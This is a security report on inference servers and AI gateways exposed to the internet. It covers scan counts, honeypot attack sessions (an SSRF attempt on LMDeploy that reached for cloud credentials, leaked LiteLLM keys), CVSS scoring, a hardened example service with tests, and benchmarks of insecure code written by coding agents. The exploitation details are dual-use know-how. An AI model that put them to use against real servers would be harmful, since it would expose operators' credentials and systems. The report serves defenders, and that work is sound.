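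A scanner has to recognize software by its replies, which is harder than finding an open port. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), an academic study of routers and similar devices, included a search for two model servers, Ollama and vLLM. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, answers on port 11434 with the text "Ollama is running". For vLLM, the researchers looked on port 8000 for a "Not Found" error in JSON. FastAPI sends that error for any path it doesn't know, so the toy service would return it too. The researchers also searched for vLLM's name, and they counted a server only if they had evidence of a model as well. They confirmed one exposed Ollama server. Few people run language models on a router, so this result is weak evidence about the rest of the internet.

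Most other scans have counted Ollama servers. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, but an operator can open it to the internet by changing one setting. It has no authentication, and its developers don't plan to add any, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) describes how Cisco's Talos team searched for Ollama with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The independent researcher insecurestack repeated the search seven months later in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the whole internet.

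| Scan | Date | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, published January 2026 | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269, all without authentication |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | over 25,000 |

The largest count is more than 150 times the smallest, mainly because the counting methods differed. SentinelLABS included every host that answered at any time in 293 days, and 36 percent of these answered only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 percent, produced three quarters of its observations. The figure of 23,000 is a better estimate of how many servers stay online, and it is close to the count from April.

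The two Shodan searches suggest a 22-fold increase in seven months. insecurestack acknowledges that Shodan has become better at recognizing Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole increase. Better recognition may still explain most of it, because SentinelLABS had found its 23,000 persistent hosts by January, after watching them mostly during 2025, and Cisco's September search probably missed the great majority of them.

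SentinelLABS also found that 48 percent of hosts advertised tool calling, and took this as a sign that they could run code or use other systems. That inference is too strong because Ollama only reports whether a model can write tool calls. A separate program has to carry them out, and a scan of Ollama can't show whether one exists.

None of the counts in the table includes vLLM, SGLang, Triton or TorchServe. More than half of the hosts in the SentinelLABS scan were on telecom networks, which include home connections, so these hosts may have little in common with a company's GPU servers.

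### Which servers are open

In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr describes how Intruder, a company that sells scanning services, tested whether AI servers were open by sending them requests. Marr collected host names from public logs of web certificates, choosing names that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai." or "llm.". The scan found more than 5,200 Ollama servers. Marr sent "Hello" to those that listed a model, and 1,652 replied, or 31 percent of the Ollama servers found.

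The true share of open servers was probably higher. A server can fail to reply because it is busy or short of memory, and one that lists its models for a stranger has already answered a request without a login. Marr's figure can't be compared with the 18 percent that Cisco found open in September 2025 to show a rising trend, as Marr does, because the two samples differ. Cisco's percentage was out of all the Ollama servers it found, most of which had no model to offer, while Marr tested only servers that listed a model.

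The same scan found more than 12,000 servers running Open WebUI, a chat page for self-hosted models, and only 24 of them lacked authentication. Open WebUI requires a login by default, which largely explains the difference from Ollama.

A server can also require a login and still be open to attackers, which a scan that only looks for a login would miss. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models and holds the keys to its owner's accounts with them. Wiz found 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways, 294 of which accepted the example administrator key `sk-1234`, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026).

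Figures for known flaws are scarcer. Marr reports that over 90 percent of sampled servers for one unnamed AI tool had serious known flaws. Scanners often infer a flaw from the version number, which doesn't show whether the operator has turned on the affected feature.

### LMDeploy's image loader

LMDeploy fetched any image address that a client sent, an SSRF flaw much like SGLang's (CVE-2026-33626). Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting attacks, reports in *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) that an attacker tried to exploit the flaw on a decoy running a vulnerable version 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database.

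The time from disclosure to attack depends on which publication date is used. LMDeploy's developers published the advisory in their own repository on April 18, 2026, three and a half days before the attack. GitHub added it to the main database on April 21 at 15:04 UTC, and the attack began at 03:35 the next morning. Sysdig set up its decoy after the advisory went live, so it could not have recorded any attacks before then.

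The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, all from one IP address in Hong Kong that may have been rented. They first tried to make the server fetch cloud credentials from Amazon's metadata service, then contact a database on the same machine. They then checked whether the server could reach an outside address, and downloaded its machine-readable list of endpoints. They also called a control endpoint that required no login and cuts the connection between machines in an LMDeploy cluster, then returned to the image loader to test three more local ports.

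Nobody had published exploit code, but the advisory named the vulnerable file and parameter. Sysdig argues that an AI model can turn such an advisory into an attack. That is plausible, although this attack was also easy to write by hand because it just put a different address in an ordinary image request. The session shows that operators can't count on having a week to patch, but not that anyone stole credentials from a real LMDeploy server.

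Version 0.12.3 fixed this flaw, but operators need a newer release because of the LMDeploy flaws found since.

### What decoys record

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, ran decoy AI servers from October 2025 to January 2026. The servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions, which analysts judged to be mainly reconnaissance, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). According to Indusface's *Agentic AI Security*, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions in 11 days. If those sessions are part of the same total, as the dates suggest, they make up 88 percent of it, and the session count is a very poor measure of how many attackers there were.

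Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a wider variety of decoys, including inference servers, gateways and AI agents, across several cloud providers. The decoys received nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Attackers began trying to exploit a code-execution flaw in LiteLLM within five days of its disclosure on April 10, 2026. Over six weeks, eight addresses sent nearly 600 requests aimed at the flaw. Another campaign tried almost 3,000 times to make LiteLLM send its keys to the attackers' servers. Zenity sells protection against such attacks and uses these results to build its products.

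Some visitors only wanted a free model, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers to power offensive tools. One had pointed an automated hacking agent at a French online shop and told it to run for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Zenity found that others used a decoy as a backup after their paid credits ran out. The Hacker News (2026) summarizes a Pillar Security report on a criminal service that scans for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tests the quality of their answers and sells access to them.

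Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several other AI services for 90 days. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives no attack counts but shows that some attackers know the software well. On LiteLLM, they read the administrator key from the running program's memory because it wasn't in a file. Where the example key worked, they asked the model for its name, which would tell them whose paid service they could use.

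By contrast, a smaller study, CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026), found that visitors to its decoy were mostly scanning and searching for credentials, and that attacks specific to AI software still seemed to be at an early stage. The decoy ran for only 72 hours, which is too short to catch many attacks that follow a new advisory.

### Ray clusters and confirmed break-ins

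Attackers have broken into Ray clusters since at least 2023. In March 2024, Oligo Security described a campaign it called ShadowRay, which used Ray's interface for submitting jobs. That interface runs whatever code it receives and required no login, so the attackers could mine cryptocurrency and collect passwords. Ray's developers disputed the CVE entry, CVE-2023-48022, because running submitted code is what Ray is for. In November 2025, Oligo reported a second wave, in which captured clusters searched for other open clusters and spread the attack to them. By then, Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the public internet, a figure that does not measure how many were attacked. Newer versions of Ray can require a token.

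Microsoft (2026) investigated three other break-ins, which targeted a LiteLLM gateway, RAGFlow, which lets language models search documents, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. None of these is a model server in the narrow sense. On LiteLLM, the attackers read passwords from the program's environment variables and used one to copy more keys from its database. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner and gave themselves a way to log in again. On RAGFlow, they altered the program to send them each new API key a user entered.

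These cases prove that such attacks succeed, but they can't establish what share of exposed servers attackers have compromised, because Microsoft's three cases are not a random sample. Scans can't measure that share either, because they check servers only from outside, where a stolen key leaves no trace. Decoys record only attempts, as in the MLflow attacks. Researchers would have to inspect a random sample of exposed servers, with the owners' permission, to estimate the share.

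### Do severity scores overstate the danger?

The two unprotected SGLang sockets disclosed in March 2026, which follow the ShadowMQ pattern, each have a severity score of 9.8. Orca Security says the score applies only when the feature behind the socket is on, and it is off on servers that only generate text. Orca knew of no attacks at the time. LMDeploy's image flaw scored lower, at 7.5, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), but an attacker targeted it within days.

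Both come from version 3.1 of CVSS, which adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for how much harm it does, and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. Ease depends on whether the attack works over a network, whether it is simple, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether another person has to take part. Both flaws get the worst rating on all four:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

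Harm depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each of which counts as 0 for none and 0.56 for high. For harm that stays within the flawed system, the formula is

6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)).

LMDeploy's record has a high rating only for confidentiality, which gives an impact score of 3.595 and a total of 7.482, rounded to 7.5. SGLang's flaws let an attacker run code, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are all rated high. That gives an impact score of 5.873 and a total of 9.760, rounded to 9.8.

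The CVSS formula leaves out how many operators use the vulnerable feature, whether strangers can reach the port, and whether attackers are interested. When an attack needs a particular configuration, scorers following the CVSS rules assume the server has it. Orca Security's score of 9.8 is therefore correct for a server with the feature on, but it exaggerates the danger if applied to every SGLang server.

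CVSS scores can also be too low. LMDeploy's 7.5, like the score for SGLang's image flaw, assumes that the harm stays within the server; without that assumption, it would be 8.6. CVSS also scores each flaw separately. CVE-2026-42271 in LiteLLM lets logged-in users run commands, but attackers could skip the login by also exploiting a flaw in Starlette, the toolkit FastAPI is built on. Microsoft believes the LiteLLM break-in probably began this way.

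CVSS has optional parts that adjust a score for available exploits, patches and the operator's own set-up. Public records usually leave these out, but operators can fill them in. For example, the socket flaws score 0 on a text-only SGLang server because they do no harm there. Operators can also check CISA's list of flaws under attack, which has included CVE-2026-42271 since June 2026. But a flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence that it can wait. LMDeploy's flaw was not listed when Sysdig published its report, hours after the attack on Sysdig's decoy.

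## How to review a model service

A reviewer can't decide who should call a function without knowing that the server exposes it, or set limits for an argument without knowing what the function does with it. That gives a review a natural order:

1. List every route and open socket of the running program.
2. Trace each one to the library functions it reaches.
3. Decide who may call it, and refuse everyone else.
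4. Remove control functions from the public service, or move them to a separate process and network.
5. Write a contract for arguments and responses.
6. Limit the process's files, network access and privileges.
7. Test the result, and repeat the review after every upgrade.

### Listing routes and sockets

The list has to come from the running program, because documentation can be wrong. vLLM's security guide leaves out /checkpoint/prepare, and TorchServe's documentation described an open port as private. In FastAPI, two lines print the routes:

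```python
for route in app.routes:
    print(route.path, getattr(route, "methods", ""))
```

The original toy service's code defines three routes, but this prints seven because FastAPI adds `/openapi.json`, a machine-readable description of the service, and three pages for viewing it in a browser. Anyone can use them to learn that `/load_weights` and `/call` exist. The attacker who tried to exploit LMDeploy's image loader on a decoy in April 2026 downloaded a similar description.

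Sockets need a separate search, since many have no route. On Linux, `ss -ltnp` lists the TCP ports on which programs are listening. A port listed with the address 127.0.0.1 accepts only local connections, while one listed with 0.0.0.0 listens on every network interface. The reviewer should run the command while the service has all its production features turned on, because several of SGLang's unprotected sockets open only with a particular feature. A scan from another machine then shows which ports the firewall blocks. Kroll counted five open ports on a default TorchServe installation, including HTTP and gRPC versions of the same functions, and noted that few users need both.

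Chandramouli and Butcher (2025), in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST, recommend comparing this inventory with live traffic. The comparison tends to reveal "shadow" endpoints, which somebody added for debugging or testing and never documented, and "zombie" endpoints, which a newer system has replaced but nobody has removed. The inventory should also name an owner for each endpoint who can tell reviewers whether it is still necessary.

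### Tracing arguments to library functions

In the toy service, /predict runs one multiplication. /load_weights calls `torch.load`, which can reach pickle and, through it, any function that Python can import. /call can run every method of the model.

Larger programs require two searches. The reviewer first follows each argument inward from the routes, then searches the code for dangerous operations (`pickle.loads`, `recv_pyobj`, `torch.load`, `eval`, `getattr`, template rendering, file opening and web requests) and checks how outside data could reach them. The second search finds internal sockets that a list of routes omits, as well as code that handles the model's own output, such as vLLM's tool-call parser.

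Static analysis tools automate part of this by modelling how data flows from "sources", where input arrives, to "sinks", where it can do damage. MITRE rates their effectiveness against exposed dangerous functions as high, but says they find only some instances. They are weakest where the caller names the function in the request, as in /call and vLLM's /collective_rpc, because the code doesn't specify which function will run. A reviewer who finds such a route can skip the analysis and assume the route can call any function.

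### Deciding who may call each function

For each route, the reviewer compares what the function can do with what the caller could already do. Customers need access to /predict, but only administrators need /load_weights, and nobody needs /call.

The server should then refuse every request that lacks the right key, including requests for routes that nobody has thought about. This check adds little delay, since hashing and comparing a key takes microseconds, whereas even the tiny model in the GRIEF experiments typically took 12 milliseconds to produce its first token. Kroll suggests that inference servers often lack authentication because checking a credential could slow them down.

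Chandramouli and Butcher recommend checking identity first, then permission, then the contents of the request. If the contents were checked first, a stranger could learn from the validation errors, for example, that a certain name is already in use. General checks such as a size limit can come before all three, because they reveal nothing and protect the login system from being overloaded with data.

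Control functions belong in a separate process from the public endpoints. If the public process has no /load_weights route, a mistake in a proxy or a key check can't expose that function. The two processes can also run under different accounts, so an attacker who takes over the public one doesn't automatically get the administrator's permissions.

### The repaired toy service

The repaired service consists of a public process and an administrator's process. Both use this file:

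```python
# shared.py
import hashlib, hmac, logging, uuid
from pathlib import Path
import torch
from fastapi import FastAPI, Request
from fastapi.exceptions import RequestValidationError
from fastapi.responses import JSONResponse
from safetensors.torch import load_file

MODELS = {
    "v1": Path("/srv/models/v1.safetensors"),
    "v2": Path("/srv/models/v2.safetensors"),
}
ACTIVE = Path("/srv/control/active")  # holds the name of the model in use

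def load_model(name: str):
    model = torch.nn.Linear(3, 1)
    model.load_state_dict(load_file(MODELS[name]))
    return model

def make_app(key_hash: str) -> FastAPI:
    app = FastAPI(openapi_url=None)

    @app.middleware("http")
    async def require_key(request: Request, call_next):
        key = request.headers.get("x-api-key", "")
        sent_hash = hashlib.sha256(key.encode()).hexdigest()
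        if not hmac.compare_digest(sent_hash, key_hash):
            return JSONResponse(status_code=401, content={"error": "unauthorized"})
        return await call_next(request)

    @app.exception_handler(RequestValidationError)
    async def invalid_request(request: Request, exc: RequestValidationError):
        return JSONResponse(status_code=422, content={"error": "invalid request"})

    @app.exception_handler(Exception)
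    async def report_error(request: Request, exc: Exception):
        reference = uuid.uuid4().hex
        logging.error("Request failed, reference %s", reference, exc_info=exc)
        return JSONResponse(
            status_code=500,
            content={"error": "internal error", "reference": reference},
        )

    return app
```

`openapi_url=None` removes the four routes that FastAPI adds. `require_key` runs before every HTTP request, whatever its path, so a route that a developer adds next year will need a key too. A stranger gets the same 401 reply for a path that exists and one that doesn't. (WebSocket connections would need their own check, but the toy has none.)

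The public process has a single route:

```python
# predict.py
import os
from typing import Annotated
import torch
from pydantic import BaseModel, ConfigDict, Field
from shared import ACTIVE, load_model, make_app

app = make_app(os.environ["CUSTOMER_KEY_HASH"])
loaded = {"name": None, "model": None}
Number = Annotated[float, Field(strict=True, ge=-1e6, le=1e6, allow_inf_nan=False)]

class PredictRequest(BaseModel):
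    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")
    inputs: Annotated[list[Number], Field(min_length=3, max_length=3)]

class PredictResponse(BaseModel):
    outputs: list[float]

@app.post("/predict", response_model=PredictResponse)
async def predict(request: PredictRequest):
    name = ACTIVE.read_text()
    if name != loaded["name"]:
        loaded.update(model=load_model(name), name=name)
    x = torch.tensor(request.inputs, dtype=torch.float32)
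    return {"outputs": loaded["model"](x).tolist()}
```

The two classes define the contract. `extra="forbid"` rejects any field that the contract doesn't list. Library functions often have optional arguments, and a handler that passes on whatever it receives would let clients set them. Rejecting unknown fields also helps honest clients, who get an error instead of a silent default when they misspell a field, but it breaks clients that send harmless extra fields. `strict=True` rejects the text "1.0" where the contract requires a number.

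The administrator's process also has one route:

```python
# admin.py
import os
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, ConfigDict
from shared import ACTIVE, load_model, make_app

app = make_app(os.environ["ADMIN_KEY_HASH"])

class LoadRequest(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")
    name: Literal["v1", "v2"]

@app.post("/load_weights")
async def load_weights(request: LoadRequest):
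    load_model(request.name)          # a damaged file fails here
    new = ACTIVE.with_suffix(".new")
    new.write_text(request.name)
    new.replace(ACTIVE)
    return {"status": "selected"}
```

The administrator sends `v1` or `v2` instead of a path. The process that receives this name tries to load the model and, if it succeeds, writes the name to a small file, which the public process reads before each prediction. If the weight file is damaged, the administrator gets an error and customers continue to get predictions from the old model. Because the weights are in safetensors format, neither process needs pickle to load them.

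Uvicorn, a web server for Python applications, can run the administrator's process on a Unix socket, a connection point in the file system that other machines can't reach. By default, every local account can use the socket, so only administrators should have access to the directory that contains it.

### Limiting what the process can do

On Linux, the program that starts services, systemd, can restrict the public process:

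```ini
[Service]
User=toy-predict
NoNewPrivileges=yes
ProtectSystem=strict
ProtectHome=yes
PrivateTmp=yes
IPAddressDeny=any
IPAddressAllow=localhost
MemoryMax=2G
```

With these settings, the process has its own account, can't gain further privileges, can't write to most of the disk or see anyone's home directory, and can't exchange data with other machines. If it uses more than 2 GiB of memory, the operating system stops it before it slows down the whole machine. The process can still read the model files it needs.

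Large servers are harder to confine. For example, vLLM keeps compiled code and other files in a cache directory and loads them without checking their integrity. Some of these file formats can run code, so anyone who can write to the directory may be able to take over the server. vLLM's developers advise operators to protect the cache as carefully as the installed program. Only the server's account should be able to write there, and operators should not copy a cache from an untrusted source.

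Environment variables are another common source of leaks. TorchServe has a setting that hides variables from its workers when the variable names match certain patterns, and Kroll found that it worked. But this denylist misses secrets whose names don't match, so it is safer to start the service without secrets it doesn't need.

### Tests that catch the next mistake

Upgrades can undo a review without any change to the operator's own code. PyTorch 2.8 stopped checking sparse tensors automatically, and three changes to vLLM in five months added code that returned raw error messages. These tests can run before every release:

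```python
import hashlib, os
import pytest
from fastapi.testclient import TestClient

os.environ["CUSTOMER_KEY_HASH"] = hashlib.sha256(b"customer").hexdigest()
os.environ["ADMIN_KEY_HASH"] = hashlib.sha256(b"admin").hexdigest()
import admin, predict

KEY = {"x-api-key": "customer"}
GOOD = {"inputs": [1, 2, 3]}
client = TestClient(predict.app, raise_server_exceptions=False)

def test_only_expected_routes():
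    assert {r.path for r in predict.app.routes} == {"/predict"}
    assert {r.path for r in admin.app.routes} == {"/load_weights"}

@pytest.mark.parametrize("app", [predict.app, admin.app])
def test_every_route_refuses_strangers(app):
    for route in app.routes:
        for method in route.methods:
            assert TestClient(app).request(method, route.path).status_code == 401

def test_customer_key_fails_on_admin_process():
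    reply = TestClient(admin.app).post(
        "/load_weights", json={"name": "v1"}, headers=KEY)
    assert reply.status_code == 401

@pytest.mark.parametrize("body, status", [
    (GOOD, 200),
    ({"inputs": [1, 2]}, 422),
    ({"inputs": [1, 2, 3, 4]}, 422),
    ({"inputs": [1000000, 0, 0]}, 200),
    ({"inputs": [1000001, 0, 0]}, 422),
    ({"inputs": [-1000000, 0, 0]}, 200),
    ({"inputs": [-1000001, 0, 0]}, 422),
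    ({"inputs": [1, 2, 3], "debug": True}, 422),
])
def test_contract(body, status):
    reply = client.post("/predict", json=body, headers=KEY)
    assert reply.status_code == status

def test_errors_reveal_nothing(monkeypatch):
    def fail(name):
        raise RuntimeError("could not open /srv/models/private-name")
    monkeypatch.setattr(predict, "load_model", fail)
    monkeypatch.setitem(predict.loaded, "name", None)
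    reply = client.post("/predict", json=GOOD, headers=KEY)
    assert reply.status_code == 500
    assert set(reply.json()) == {"error", "reference"}
    assert "private-name" not in reply.text
```

The tests assume that the model files are in place. The first test fails whenever a route is added or removed, so a person has to look at the change. The contract test tries values at each limit and just past it, because programmers often write "less than" where they mean "at most".

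These tests run inside Python, so they can't detect an open port. Kroll recommends an automated check that the management interfaces are unreachable from outside, with an alert if that changes. The check has to run from another machine.

### What the repaired service still risks

A customer can copy the toy's model with four valid requests. The input (0, 0, 0) returns the bias, 0.5. The inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return 1, −0.5 and 2.5, and subtracting the bias from each gives the weights 0.5, −1 and 2. No contract can prevent this, because the answers are what the customer pays for. A large model is far harder to copy, but customers can still learn something about it from its answers.

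A flaw in Python, PyTorch, FastAPI or the safetensors reader could also let an attacker take over the public process. The attacker could then read both models, contact any other service on the same machine, and falsify answers until someone restarted the process. Someone who steals the administrator's key could switch customers to the older model, but only if they also have access to the Unix socket.

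### Which step would have stopped which flaw

The next table lists flaws from earlier in the report and, for each one, the earliest step in the procedure that would have been enough to address it. We assume that the reviewer can change code as well as settings.

| Flaw | Step | What the reviewer would have done |
|---|---|---|
| TorchServe's open management port (ShellTorch) | 1 | seen the port listening on every interface and closed it |
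| Unpickling sockets in vLLM, SGLang and other servers (ShadowMQ) | 1 | found the sockets and isolated them |
| LMCache's open port; llama.cpp's RPC server (CVE-2026-137567) | 1 | the same |
| vLLM's `eval()` on tool calls (CVE-2025-9141) | 2 | found that model output reached `eval()` and replaced it |
| SGLang's chat templates without a sandbox (CVE-2026-5760) | 2 | found the template code and added a sandbox |
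| SGLang's broadcast of weights (CVE-2026-15978) | 3 | required an administrator's key |
| SGLang's keys in /server_info (CVE-2026-15977) | 3 | the same |
| Gradio's callable methods (CVE-2024-1561) | 4 | removed every method that the page didn't need |
| SGLang's pickled weights (CVE-2025-10164) | 4 | moved the route to a private training network |
| vLLM's unlimited `n` (CVE-2026-34756) | 5 | set a maximum |
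| llama.cpp's negative number (CVE-2026-21869) | 5 | set a minimum of 0 |
| SGLang's upload path (CVE-2026-7302) | 5 | ignored the client's filename |
| Triton's leaked memory name (CVE-2025-23320) | 5 | replaced the error text with a fixed message |
| MLflow's requests to internal addresses (CVE-2026-64849) | 6 | blocked connections to internal machines and the metadata service |
| LMDeploy's outgoing socket (CVE-2026-76850) | 6 | allowed connections only to known machines |
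| vLLM's sparse tensors (CVE-2025-62164) | 7 | tested an invalid position after upgrading PyTorch |
| Memory addresses in vLLM's new endpoints (CVE-2026-54236) | 7 | sent a damaged image to each new endpoint |
| vLLM's misread paths in its key check (CVE-2026-48746) | none | a standards-compliant proxy would have blocked it |
| vLLM's prompt-cache timing (CVE-2025-46570) | none | salts or separate servers prevent it |
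| One client starving eight others in vLLM | none | limits on work per customer would reduce it |
| vLLM's corrupted answers (CVE-2026-7141) | none | separate servers contain it |

This is hindsight, which makes the procedure look better than it is. Any reviewer could think to close an open port, but one who had never heard of sparse tensors probably wouldn't have thought to test one with an invalid position. The early steps are therefore more dependable than the later ones. The last three flaws come from customers sharing one server, so checking individual requests cannot remove them.

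### Is a reverse proxy enough?

vLLM's developers call a reverse proxy with an allowlist the most effective approach to protecting the server's endpoints. In nginx, a widely used proxy, the toy's allowlist looks like this:

```nginx
limit_req_zone $http_x_api_key zone=keys:10m rate=10r/s;

server {
    listen 443 ssl;
    ssl_certificate     /etc/ssl/toy.crt;
    ssl_certificate_key /etc/ssl/toy.key;

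    location = /predict {
        limit_except POST { deny all; }
        client_max_body_size 1k;
        limit_req zone=keys burst=20;
        proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:8000/predict;
    }
    location / { return 404; }
}
```

nginx forwards POST requests for /predict and answers everything else itself. The `proxy_pass` line contains the path, so the service receives the path that nginx approved and not the client's own spelling of it. A body of 1,024 bytes should pass the size limit, and one of 1,025 should get status 413.

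Such a proxy blocks all the stray routes, including ones the operator has never heard of. With vLLM, it blocks /invocations, /pause and /collective_rpc, and would also have stopped the misread paths. It is the most effective single measure for an operator who can't change the server's code.

A proxy that only filters routes does little to stop harmful values on the routes it permits. A chat service has to forward /v1/chat/completions, where clients could send vLLM an enormous `n`, a malicious embedding or an internal image address. vLLM's developers suggest that the proxy also check request bodies. This helps with simple limits, but the proxy and the server may parse the same JSON differently. For example, if a body contains `n` twice, some parsers keep the first value and others the last. The server should therefore enforce its own limits.

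The proxy also can't protect a port that traffic can reach without going through it. An attacker who breaks into any machine on the internal network can connect to the model server directly. Chandramouli and Butcher list this as a weakness of a single gateway at the edge of a network. They suggest that services accept traffic only from the gateway, or that the gateway attach a credential to each request to prove the request passed through it. They also want servers to validate requests at every hop, including those from other internal services.

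Chandramouli and Butcher warn that a rate limit on total traffic lets one heavy user crowd out the rest, so each user needs a separate limit. They also prefer limits set over short periods. A client allowed 24,000 requests a day could use them all in the morning, and its later requests would fail until midnight. A limit of about 17 a minute allows nearly the same daily total but causes only brief failures.

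### How published guidance compares

The most useful advice in CWE-749, the shortest of the relevant guides, is to sort functions by who needs them. CWE-749 also tells developers who must expose a method to "protect against all possible vulnerabilities", which is too vague for a reviewer to act on.

Chandramouli and Butcher are much more specific. They make 26 recommendations, divided into basic ones, which every organization should adopt immediately, and advanced ones, which depend on risk. Checking that a request has the right fields is basic, but checking that a number lies within a range is advanced. That division suits an ordinary business API better than a model server, where a missing maximum or a negative number can crash the whole service. Range checks should count as basic for model servers. One advanced recommendation, to declare a number as unsigned if it can never be negative,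 would have prevented llama.cpp's flaw.

OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security, publishes a list of the ten main API risks. Three concern authorization, and others cover resource use and SSRF, but none is specifically about deserialization. A reviewer who used only this list could miss the pickle flaws. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies published in April 2024, is for organizations that run AI systems built by others. It recommends authentication and input checks for exposed APIs, and strict isolation of the storage for model weights. Its priorities are sound, but it is too general to help a reviewer find a particular socket or function.

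### Services written by coding models

Coding models now write many new services, and a good share of those that work are insecure. BaxBench, the main test of this, gives a model the specification of a web service to write. It then runs ordinary tests to see whether the service works, and real exploits to see whether it resists attack.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, ran Claude Opus 4.7 on its 28 scenarios in two Python frameworks, FastAPI and Flask. von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, tested older models in 14 frameworks and used an AI pipeline to create 40 new scenarios, called AutoBaxBench. The best model they tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

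| Test | Services that worked | Worked and resisted every exploit | Share of working services that an exploit broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, FastAPI (Farinha) | 82% | 57% | 30% |
| BaxBench, Flask (Farinha) | 86% | 64% | 25% |
| BaxBench, all frameworks (von Arx and colleagues) | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench (von Arx and colleagues) | 83% | 36% | 57% |

The last two rows are for the same model, so the share of insecure services depends heavily on the tasks and on how thorough the exploits are. When von Arx and colleagues ran their generated exploits on services written for the original BaxBench, those exploits found more than twice as many insecure services as the original ones had. All these figures are therefore minimums. The researchers left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources because the tests for them were unreliable, so a flaw like vLLM's unlimited `n` would not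 count in their results.

Newer models do better. Claude Fable 5.1 led Endor Labs' leaderboard in September 2026 for both working and secure code, on tasks from real software projects. These benchmarks cover general software rather than model servers, so they don't measure how often a coding model would write code that unpickles a client's data.

Giving a model security requirements can make the services it writes more secure but less likely to work. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 requirements chosen from a security manual, and the share of working services that resisted every exploit rose from 65 to 86 percent. Because fewer services worked, the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. One service failed because it rejected an unknown field that the test sent, as the toy's contract would. The specification for strict code therefore needs to define how strict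 the code should be. Farinha wrote the manual and generated only one service per task, so these results need repeating.

Insecure code already in a project can make new code less secure. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked three coding agents to add a web service to a project that already contained others. Insecure existing services lowered the rate of correct and secure new services by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4, although the new service didn't need any of their code. In real C and C++ projects, where the agents had to rely on the surrounding code, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4 points. This is a good reason to delete /call instead of blocking it, since an agent could copy its design when writing the next route. Human developers spread the ShadowMQ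 flaw in much the same way.

An agent's instructions can affect how much harm insecure neighbouring code does. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the project's existing style, the harm grew, and for GLM 5.3 it doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. A general reminder to follow security best practices reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that the less secure of two agents was less than half as likely as the other to plan and test for security needs that the task didn't mention. A developer can do some of that planning for the agent by including the contract and the tests in the task.

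Coding agents can also help with reviews. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code the agents had just written, they identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. Repairing flaws is harder, and on 353 tasks in *SecProbe* (2026), no agent fully passed more than 30 percent of its runs, although many made partial repairs. A partial repair can look finished, as vLLM's first two fixes for its sparse-tensor flaw did, so the reviewer should rerun the tests on any fix an agent proposes.
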